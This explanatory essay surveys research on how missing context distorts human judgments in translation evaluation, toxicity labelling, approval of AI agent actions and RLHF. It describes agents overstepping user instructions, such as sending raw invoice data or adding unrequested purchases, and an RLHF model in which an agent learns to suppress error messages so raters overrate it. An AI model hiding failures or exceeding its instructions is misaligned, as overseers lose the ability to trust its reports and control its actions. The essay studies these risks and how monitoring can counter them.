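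*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested claims from WMT's 2019 comparison that machines translated as well as humans or better, giving evaluators the neighbouring source sentences and the full source article. For English to German, the machine had been rated better than humans but was now rated only equal. For English to Russian, evaluators preferred the human translation. For German to English, the professional translators among the evaluators preferred one of two human translations to the machine's. But Toral also introduced the professional translators and changed how evaluators compared the texts, so the results don't show how much of the change came from context.

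### What it costs to show the whole document

WMT gave raters context in two steps. In 2019 they scored an article's segments (roughly, its sentences) one at a time and in order, unable to look back or ahead, and then scored the whole article. In 2020 most of the raters who judged translations out of English saw the entire article on one screen and could change earlier scores. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compares the records from the two years, which cover nearly 400,000 segment scores.

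The average time for a task of 200 segments rose by 68%, from 66 minutes to 111. The average time to score one segment rose by 47%, from 16 seconds to 24. Raters took 74% longer on articles with over 20 segments and 37% longer on those with fewer than ten. They spent 66% longer on the first three segments of an article but 20% longer on the last three, which suggests that they read ahead before they started scoring.

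Raters could now revise their scores, but they changed only 1.9% of them and made no revisions on 91% of articles. They may have had little to correct because they had already read ahead, or they may have been reluctant to go back. Either way, a developer who adds context after a rater has given a verdict cannot count on the rater to reconsider it.

The benefits were harder to measure than the drawbacks. Raters agreed with each other somewhat more about whole articles in 2020, but less about the average of their segment scores. The two years also had different texts and systems, so the interface may not be the only cause of either change. Grundkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the full-article screen produced more reliable ratings of articles, but leave open whether raters judged individual segments better.

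Isolated questions can also take longer to answer. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* that professional translators took 76 seconds per segment without context and 61 seconds per segment within a document. A rater who gets unrelated segments has to work out a new subject each time. These timings don't contradict the earlier result, since WMT's 2019 raters read the segments in order and so already had part of the context.

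### Why displaying the document may not be enough

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether raters' scores reflect the document at all. They studied error span annotation, the method used in recent WMT comparisons. Raters see the full document, mark the errors in each segment as major or minor, and give the segment a score from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segments' scores. This assumes that raters will lower a segment's score if it clashes with the rest of the document.

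To test this assumption, the researchers took English texts from WMT's 2025 comparison and their Korean translations by nine AI systems and one human. They built mixed documents in which neighbouring segments came from different translators, so the style, level of politeness and names of things could change from one sentence to the next. Ten professional translators gave 18,420 judgments on isolated segments, ordinary documents and mixed documents.

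The average scores were almost the same, at 85.6 for isolated segments, 86.1 for ordinary documents and 86.9 for mixed ones. Raters also marked about the same number of errors per segment, 2.31 in ordinary documents and 2.37 in mixed ones. Yet people could see the inconsistency in mixed documents when asked about it. In a separate test, three raters compared 102 pairs of passages and said which one read like the work of a single translator. They picked the ordinary passage 87% of the time.

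Kim and colleagues blame the rating form, which has no place to record faults between segments. Raters may also have noticed the changes of style and not minded them much. The mixed documents were also a limited test, since mixing can make names and tone inconsistent but cannot produce a wrongly translated pronoun. The study covers only one language pair and one rating method.

These results also change how the 2018 findings apply today. The ten translators ranked in nearly the same order whether raters saw isolated segments or full documents, and on both measures Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model from Google, shared the top group with the human translator. Systems that can read a whole document may now make fewer of the mistakes that are visible only across a document, or they may still make them and the rating form doesn't record them. Asking raters directly whether a document is consistent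 would help settle this.

WMT has continued to add context. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to give raters the surrounding document, screenshots of the original page for social media posts, and the original video for spoken dialogue. It also planned contrastive evaluation, in which raters compare translations of the same text. The plan did not settle the details of the rating form, including whether raters would judge the document as a whole.

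### Labelling comments with and without the conversation

Missing context mostly hides errors in translation, but in moderation it can make a comment look better or worse than it is. "Nope, I don't think so" is harmless by itself but rude as a reply to "might it be that I am sincere?" Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), who give this example in *Toxicity Detection*, had two groups of crowd workers label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the title of the discussion and the previous comment. Three people in each group judged each comment, and the label was the average of their judgments, rounded to toxic or not toxic.

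The label differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became harmless. The 5.2% is low because most comments are harmless with or without context. Raters who didn't see the context missed nine of the 16 comments that raters who saw it labelled toxic. A developer who wants to find toxic comments would care more about that figure than about the 5.2%, though it rests on very few cases. In a larger sample, where each group labelled a different set of 10,000 comments, the toxic share was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it.

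In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments from news sites, each already labelled by about ten people without context, and had five new people label each one with the previous comment in view. With context, the share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for 66.1%. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds less toxic if the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". When the researchers reduced the shares to a single label for each comment, toxic or not, 94.7% of the labels stayed the same. They describe the fall as consistent with the 2020 study, but that study had found a rise.

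Part of the fall may be an artefact of comparing ten raters with five. Suppose each rater has a 5% chance of calling a certain comment toxic, with or without context. The chance that at least one rater does so is 40% with ten raters but only 23% with five. The share of raters calling it toxic would then fall in about 31% of cases and rise in about 21%, even though context made no difference. The imbalance that Xenos and colleagues found is larger, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

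Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, made a cleaner comparison and found a larger effect. They had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets together with the earlier tweets in the thread. About three months later, workers from the same pool labelled the tweets alone, with the same guidelines and the same number of people per tweet (three). Workers labelled 1,472 tweets (18%) abusive without context and 800 (10%) with it. So at least 8% of the labels changed, and more if some tweets were labelled abusive only in context.

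Context seemed to change verdicts most for tweets in long threads. It cut the number of abusive labels by 42% in the shortest threads and by 56% in the longest. Workers who saw the thread labelled 12% of tweets abusive when one earlier tweet came before them, but only 6% when more than five did. Context doesn't explain all of that difference, since workers also found tweets from long threads less abusive when they saw them alone.

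None of the three studies had two separate groups label the same comments without context, so it is unclear how many labels would have changed anyway. For the tweets, other workers following different guidelines had originally labeled 1,931 as abusive. Different workers and guidelines thus changed the count by 459, about two-thirds as much as context did. This is a reason to trust Menini and colleagues' comparison more than that of Xenos and colleagues, whose two sets of labels came from separate projects.

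Whether context makes a comment seem more or less insulting probably depends on how people talk in each place. Wikipedia's discussion pages are mostly polite on the surface, so context is more likely to reveal a hidden insult. On Twitter, where friends often swear at each other, it is more likely to show that no insult was meant. In both cases, raters without context seem to rely on the wording, and seeing the context corrects their verdicts where the wording is misleading.

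More context does not help if raters ignore it. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the earlier comments, the workers tended to stop reading the comments altogether. The researchers went back to showing a single previous comment and asked whether it was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic, which workers could not answer without reading it. That question may have influenced the labels, since it asked workers to look for toxicity. Their experience still supports the lesson from the Korean translations that raters use context more reliably when a question requires them to.

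### Which verdicts depend on context?

Items that refer to earlier text are the easiest to recognise as needing context. In *BLONDE*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) had eight professional translators check machine translations of 2,632 sentences from Chinese web novels. They found errors that break the coherence of the document in 72% of the sentences and errors visible in the sentence itself in 51%. The counts imply that about 32% had only coherence errors, so a rater who saw those sentences alone would have passed them. Many coherence errors came from words that Chinese leaves out. Where the original omits "she", the machine may write "he", and the English sentence reads equally well with either. Novels are an extreme case because they keep returning to the same characters. In 150 sentences of news, the 2020 follow-up found only 12 machine translations with an error that was visible only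 in the wider text and fitted no other category. Even at that rate, if such errors fall at random, an eight-sentence article has about an even chance of containing one.

When a snippet says "she" or "the trial" without identifying the woman or the trial, raters can tell that something is missing, and a developer can often rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone. Inconsistent terms are harder to notice because each one can look fine by itself. "WeChat Move" looks like a complete and plausible name until the reader sees another name for the same app. Similarly, a medical summary might say "deaths" in one sentence and "deaths in hospital" in the next, and a rater would have to see both to ask which one the trial measured.

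Irony and swearing also make a verdict depend on context, because the wording can suggest something the writer doesn't mean. One of Menini and colleagues' examples is a tweet that jokingly calls some victims "the worst" to mock a university trustee whose sympathy for them was in doubt. They also measured the association between swear words and the label "abusive", on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.77 when workers saw the tweet alone and 0.39 when they saw the thread.

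Raters need a different kind of context, the source text, to detect omissions. The heavily edited human translation in the 2020 follow-up left out part of the meaning in 62 of 150 sentences, compared with 22 for the first human translation. Raters who could see the Chinese strongly preferred the first translation, by 57% to 33% on single sentences and 64% to 27% on articles. Raters who saw only the English had no significant preference, and on whole articles they leaned towards the version with more omissions. Seeing more of the translation did not help them because it did not contain the missing content.

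Software can pick out some of the items that need context. Xenos and colleagues trained a language model to predict how much people's judgment of a comment would change if they saw the one before it. Given only the text of two comments, one sensitive to context and one not, the model ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. The researchers then used it to select 250 comments from about two million, and raters found the previous comment helpful more often for these than for 250 random ones. A developer could use such a model to show context only where it is likely to matter, avoiding much of the extra reading time. It would work best when the need for context shows in the wording, as with an unexplained "she" or a swear word, and worst for omissions and inconsistent names, which often don't show there.

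## What goes wrong when people approve an AI agent's actions one at a time?

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching an inbox, copying data into a file and sending the file to someone. Before a step that could do harm, many agents pause and show an approval prompt, which describes the step and asks a person to permit or refuse it. The context missing from the prompt is mostly what the agent has read, copied and changed since the user gave it the task.

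Programming agents often show only the command they want to run when they ask for approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs a script that the prompt doesn't show. A person who approves the command permits whatever the script contains. Even a command that always does the same thing can be harmless or destructive depending on the circumstances. "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved version, which can delete someone's unsaved work if there is any. Anthropic now gives its automated checker the state of the project before the agent runs such a command.

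### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who sees only this request has good reason to approve it, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

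Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of violation. A reviewer can see a local violation from the proposed action alone, as when an agent tries to send a file to someone the user has ruled out. A reviewer can see a cumulative violation only by connecting the action with earlier steps or with the origin of the material. A prompt that highlights the recipient would expose the first kind, but in the invoice case it would only confirm that the recipient is correct. If the agent would have used the same file name for a list of totals, the prompt looks the same whether the request is safe or unsafe. The fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1, so reading the prompt doesn't change the odds, however carefully the reviewer reads it.

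Cumulative violations can occur without forbidden data. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) includes cases where every step stays below a limit but the total exceeds it. If an agent has a budget of $500 and asks for approval of six purchases at $90 each, every purchase looks affordable, but the sixth brings the total to $540. In a second type of violation, a figure passes a check and then changes before the work is finished. A third type closely resembles a question asked in isolation, because the reviewer sees a file that supports one decision, while the full submission supports a different one.

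An agent can have formal permission to take a step that doesn't fit the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle approval requests. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. An approval prompt usually covers only what the agent is allowed to do, so the person has to remember what it was meant to do.

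### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps by assigning 80 volunteers to four approval screens, 20 to each. After two practice trials, each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. The unsafe requests included both local and cumulative violations.

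The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the decision. It quoted the instructions at the top, showed the pending action beside the file's history, and briefly summarized their combined effect, with links to the supporting events. In the invoice case, the summary stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the approved auditor. The summary did not label this a violation, so the volunteers still had to compare it with the instructions.

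| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from having more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the third, and by another 8.3 points when the facts were better organised. If all the decisions were independent, chance would produce a drop as large as the first less than once in a thousand times. The decisions were not fully independent, as with the translation ratings, but the drop is probably real.

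The effect of organisation is much less certain. After adjusting for task type, task length and differences between volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that organisation saved time is slightly better. The median decision was about five seconds faster than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

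The first two screens did not show the user's instructions. A real user wrote the instructions and may remember them, so the 55% may be too high for people who supervise their own agents. The omission also means that the third screen added both the task and the agent's history, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Even on the best screen, volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests, compared with 66 on the first. Missing or badly arranged context therefore accounts for a little over half of the errors on the first screen, and the rest must have other causes, such as inattention or difficulty following the evidence. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 requests with the organised screen and seven of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain such a chain, and that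 a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 110 of 120 to 103, a decline small enough to be due to chance. If the decline is real, it matters a lot where violations are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were unsafe and people approved safe and unsafe requests at the same rates as in the experiment, those using the short description would approve 55 unsafe requests and refuse 825 legitimate ones. With the organised screen, they would approve 24 unsafe requests, refuse about 1,400 legitimate ones, and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding. That may be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft.

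The volunteers were unpaid and came from social media communities, so professional reviewers might do better. But half of the requests were unsafe, which probably made the volunteers more suspicious than people who rarely see unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues did not publish a plan for their analysis beforehand, and they describe the results as exploratory.

### Reports of damaged files

Evidence from ordinary use is less controlled, but it shows that uninformative prompts have contributed to real losses. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing files or researchers showing that they could. The user's review was one of the causes in 105 of them. In 31 of these, the approval prompt did not make the command's effects clear, and in 80 the user had let the agent proceed without asking. Six reports involved both.

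One approval prompt in the study came from Codex, an OpenAI programming agent. The user had asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched for the old and new words. Someone who does not read code fluently could not tell that the code changed only one word, or notice if it changed something else. The prompt also offered to stop asking about edits made with the same command.

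Public reports can't show how often approval prompts fail, because people write about the files they lost and rarely about the files a prompt saved. The 80 automatic approvals aren't examples of misleading prompts either, since nobody saw a prompt. But Zhong and colleagues connect automatic approval to misleading prompts, arguing that users turn approval off to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session, many of them hard to interpret.

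### Overseers who check and still miss the fault

People can also miss a fault even when they have the time and means to look for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could reread the requirements, inspect the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

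In one task the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, since the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. The missing context was therefore the result of a test that nobody had run, rather than a document that someone had withheld.

Participants made 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. They did some extra checking in 65 of them, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. They produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 attempts and recognised what it meant in 30. They fixed 28 defects, including two that they found without a targeted test. In 34 (79%) of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so they seldom suspected that they had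 missed anything.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Success also varied by task, from 8% to 75%. People may also have become more watchful after an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is weak evidence. The participants judged finished code and did not approve individual steps, but a person who approves steps has the same difficulty, usually with less time and fewer ways to run a test.

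People given an agent's history may still miss the error in it. In three user studies, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed errors in displays that list and summarise an agent's steps. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that rows of green check marks beside the agent's requirements may have contributed, since some of the marks were incorrect. The organised screen in the invoice experiment carries a similar risk, because a person may trust its statement of the combined effect without opening the events behind it.

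Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Reading the code can't replace a log or audit, because an agent may delete a file or read a password without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

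The survey relies on self-reports from a non-representative sample. Still, developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of a file together, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny. These developers may simply be more careful, but Wu and colleagues point out that a diff also gives a person something concrete to check.

### Approval fatigue

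Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, whereas context loss comes from what each request leaves out. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a rested, competent person would approve the same prompt if it were their first of the day. If they would refuse it, the prompt contained enough information and fatigue may explain the mistake. If they would also approve it, as in the invoice case, rest would not have helped.

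Anthropic ran an experiment in which the approval prompt did contain enough information. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent, and once in each session replaced a prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue within the session could explain that difference, but it cannot be the main reason for the approvals, since most testers approved the command even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or felt that nothing was at stake in a test environment. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

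Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use. A careful person would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which is more telling. A plan gives people more to disagree with because it shows the goal and how the steps fit together. Users may also reject a plan because it is clumsy or incomplete, which is rarely true of a single harmless command.

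Asking fewer questions does not by itself make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding travel insurance for $12 or reading recent bank transactions. Participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, most of them after participants were asked and approved them.

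Both groups knew the task, and the prompts described each action in plain language, so missing context was not the obvious cause. Fatigue probably wasn't the cause either, since there were only 18 actions. Yan counted anything outside the original request as excessive, but some participants may have welcomed the extra help. For example, 88% of those who decided on every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

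### How fatigue and missing context make each other worse

People learn not to read approval prompts that lack context. If a request looks the same whether it is safe or unsafe, reading it takes time and never changes the answer, so it is sensible to click "approve" without reading. The habit then carries over to prompts that do show a problem, such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's test.

Fatigue in turn makes people lose context they once had. Suppose the agent in the invoice example had asked for permission to copy the raw rows and, several requests later, to send the file. An attentive user could connect the two requests, but a user who clicked through the first would not remember it and would judge the second without that history, even though the agent had disclosed everything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that an approver must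 keep track of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions at every decision, and that current interfaces do not support this.

Tired users also give blanket permissions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An approval that made sense for one file then covers later files that the user never considered. Salerno and colleagues warn developers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A system that learned from such approvals when to stop asking would ask less often about the actions users had been approving with little attention.

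Giving people more context can also add to their workload. In the invoice experiment, the full log added about 22 seconds to the median decision, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 requests. Volunteers also rated both fuller screens as much more demanding than the short description. Developers who add context therefore need to ask fewer questions, or people will stop reading it.

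*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several ways products already do this. Some ask the user to approve a whole plan. Others let the agent work freely in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask only when it needs something outside. A plan shows how the steps fit together, but the user approves it before the agent has done anything, so it would not show that the agent later copied raw rows into the report. In a sandbox, the agent could copy the rows without asking. It would ask only before sending the file, and the user would again need to know where the file came from.

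Another option is to ask after the effects are known. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user reviews them and decides whether to keep them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the system held the changes for the user's decision in the other three. The test did not measure whether users would spot the damage in those three. This approach also can't undo the harm if an agent reads a secret, so the system still has to ask before the agent reads sensitive files.

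Software can keep the history that people forget. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor in which each new file inherits the origins of everything the agent read to make it, so report.csv would carry a record of the raw invoices. The monitor detected 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier steps, it detected only 16 of the 80, which shows that software needs this context too. Similarly, the miss rate of Anthropic's automated checker on a set of simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes that mainly gave it more context.

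When the monitor could block actions, the number of test runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to six out of 120 for one small AI model and from 58 to seven for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the monitor detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. It also blocked whatever it could not assess, so the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues propose sending these cases to a person, with a note on what evidence is missing. The person would get fewer questions, but these would have the least context, and the person would need a way to get the missing evidence before answering.

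## What does an AI learn from verdicts based on a partial view?

When developers use verdicts to train an AI rather than to approve single actions, RLHF rewards the AI for what raters believe it did, even if they saw only part of its behavior. Lang and colleagues worked out the consequences in a mathematical model, and other researchers have looked for similar effects in language models.

### A model of the partial view

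In the model, s stands for a complete run of the AI, from the start of a task to the end. Each run has a true return, G(s), which is the value the rater would give it if they knew everything that happened. The rater sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file. From this they form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each run that might lie behind the observation. Their estimate of the value is the average over those possible runs, weighted by probability:

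(B·G)(o) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ given o) × G(s′)

The rater compares observations using the standard RLHF choice formula, with these estimates as the scores. RLHF normally takes for granted that the rater saw everything, so it credits the estimate to the run that actually took place. The return it infers is

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Two runs that look the same to the rater therefore get the same score, however much their true returns differ.

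Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages. In illustrative numbers, an untouched system is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the rater also objects to the hiding. An untouched system and a hidden failure both leave an empty log. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks it 90% likely that the agent touched nothing would estimate the outcome's value as 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

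A visible failure gets its true value of −5, so the hidden failure scores 4.4 points higher although its true value is one point lower. Under the choice formula, the rater would prefer the empty log to the log with the error about 99% of the time.

### Two kinds of misleading success

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short, or zero if it doesn't:

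E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

The hidden failure has an overestimation error of 5.4. The untouched system has an underestimation error of 0.6 because the rater slightly suspects the agent even when it has done nothing.

A policy is the rule by which an AI chooses its actions. Its true performance, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces, and its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy can have in comparison with a reference policy:

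- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because raters overrate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower J. It gives raters a more accurate picture, at too high a price.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

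Their main theorem connects these faults to training. It assumes that a given run always produces the same observation. If one policy is optimal for J but not for J_obs, and another is optimal for J_obs but not for J, then the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the first. RLHF selects a policy that is optimal for J_obs if it has unlimited comparisons and the raters follow the choice formula.

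The theorem holds because, for any policy, J_obs minus J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification. The theorem does not specify how much true performance the AI loses, which depends on the task and on what raters believe.

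### Why a suspicious rater is not enough

In the full version of the example, the agent first installs some drivers, which is worth one point, and then decides whether to try installing CUDA. Success adds ten points, a visible failure subtracts five, and a hidden failure subtracts six. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and the rater again thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure when the log shows nothing after the drivers.

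| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return that RLHF infers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Attempts CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA with errors hidden | 3.0 | 5.7 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. A rater who strongly suspected hidden failures could prevent this. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, RLHF favors hiding as long as the rater thinks a hidden failure is less than 5/(5 + r) likely. With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 83%.

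After training, that much suspicion would be justified, because the agent now always attempts the installation and suppresses errors, so every log that ends after the drivers conceals a failure. The rater's 10% is out of date, but the model keeps it fixed. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, because J_obs would then equal J. Real raters don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) addresses this by treating the agent and its monitor as players in a game, each able to adapt to the other. It argues that tests of fixed models reveal little about how deception develops when training repeatedly optimises an AI against an evaluator's feedback.

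A suspicious rater can also do harm. Suppose that the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop. If the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they will value stopping at −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average. RLHF then favours an attempt that will probably fail, only because it shows that the agent isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. A trusting rater would instead teach the agent to make the attempt and hide any errors.

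In this case, the levels of suspicion between the two don't lead to the right policy either. If the AI makes an attempt and hides its errors, the log either records a success or is the same as if the AI had stopped, so on average hiding errors always scores higher than stopping.

The same difficulty arises in Lang and colleagues' other example, where an agent has to install NumPy, a numerical package. A successful installation produces no message unless the agent turns on a long log that the rater dislikes. The agent learns to skip the installation if the rater assumes that silence means success, and to produce the long log if the rater distrusts silence. RLHF doesn't select the best policy, which is to install NumPy without the log, in either case.

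### If the developer knows what the rater believes

A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them by treating the score of −0.6 as a weighted average of two possibilities, rather than as the score for a hidden failure. If the developer also knew that an untouched system is worth 0, they could work out that a hidden failure is worth −6.

Verdicts don't always reveal how much the rater values each outcome. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so verdicts based on the log reveal only the average value of the two cases. Suppose the rater thinks the cases equally likely and both are really worth 11. The verdicts would be the same if success with errors suppressed were worth 111 and success with errors visible were worth −89. An AI trained on the values 111 and −89 would learn to suppress errors, even if the developer had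 modelled the rater perfectly.

Lang and colleagues call what the verdicts leave undetermined the ambiguity. It is the set of changes to the returns, written ker B ∩ im Γ, that meet two conditions. First, the rater's average of the change must be zero for every observation, so that no verdict would differ. Second, the change must be one that could come from giving different values to the individual states the AI passes through. If zero is the only change that meets both conditions, unlimited verdicts determine the true return up to an added constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best.

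The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the rater can't tell a silent success from a skipped installation. The rater's verdicts on other logs, each with only one possible explanation, determine the value of stopping after the previous step. The developer can then work out the value of a silent success from the rater's estimate for the log that both runs share. So a rater doesn't have to see everything, provided that the other verdicts supply the missing information and the developer knows how the rater interprets a silent log.

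Lang and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Standard RLHF produced a suboptimal policy every time. The method that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. In the fourth, its policy still hid errors because the verdicts were ambiguous. One of the three successes was also in an ambiguous setting, and the researchers attributed it to luck. These results confirm the mathematics but give little idea of how the method would work with people, because the method used the simulated rater's exact beliefs. Lang and colleagues did prove that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return when there is no ambiguity.

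### Recording what raters think they saw

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes raters as forming beliefs about a few features that matter to them, which is more realistic than assuming they assign a probability to every possible run of an AI. The paper mentions an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it, so people approved. A developer who knew that people believed the hand was holding the ball could count their approval in favour of grasping rather than what the hand actually did.

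In this model, the true return is the sum of the features present in a run, each multiplied by its value to the rater. The verdict is the same sum over the features the rater believes are present. If the developer knows these beliefs and has enough varied verdicts, they can find the values by solving a set of linear equations.

Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who reviews computer code and misses a security vulnerability. Suppose, for illustration, that working code is worth 2 points and a vulnerability −10. The rater gives the flawed code a score of 2. If they never notice a vulnerability in anything they review, the AI can't learn from their verdicts how bad one is, and even a return that rewards vulnerabilities fits the data perfectly.

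Suppose the rater also gives a score of −8 to a second piece of working code, this time noticing its vulnerability. A developer who knows what the rater believed in each case can work out that a vulnerability is worth −10 and lower the first piece's score to −8, even though the rater still hasn't found the vulnerability in it. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the verdicts leave no ambiguity of this kind. One sufficient condition is that the beliefs raters form about the items they judge can be combined mathematically to represent the features of every possible run. This condition requires raters to notice each kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time.

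In the drug trial, this would mean recording what the rater thought the table of deaths covered. If the rater thought it covered the whole trial, their approval of "the drug halved deaths" would count in favour of summaries that are true of the whole trial, but not in favour of this one. The method needs some verdicts from raters who know that the table stops at discharge, and the developer must know which raters were mistaken.

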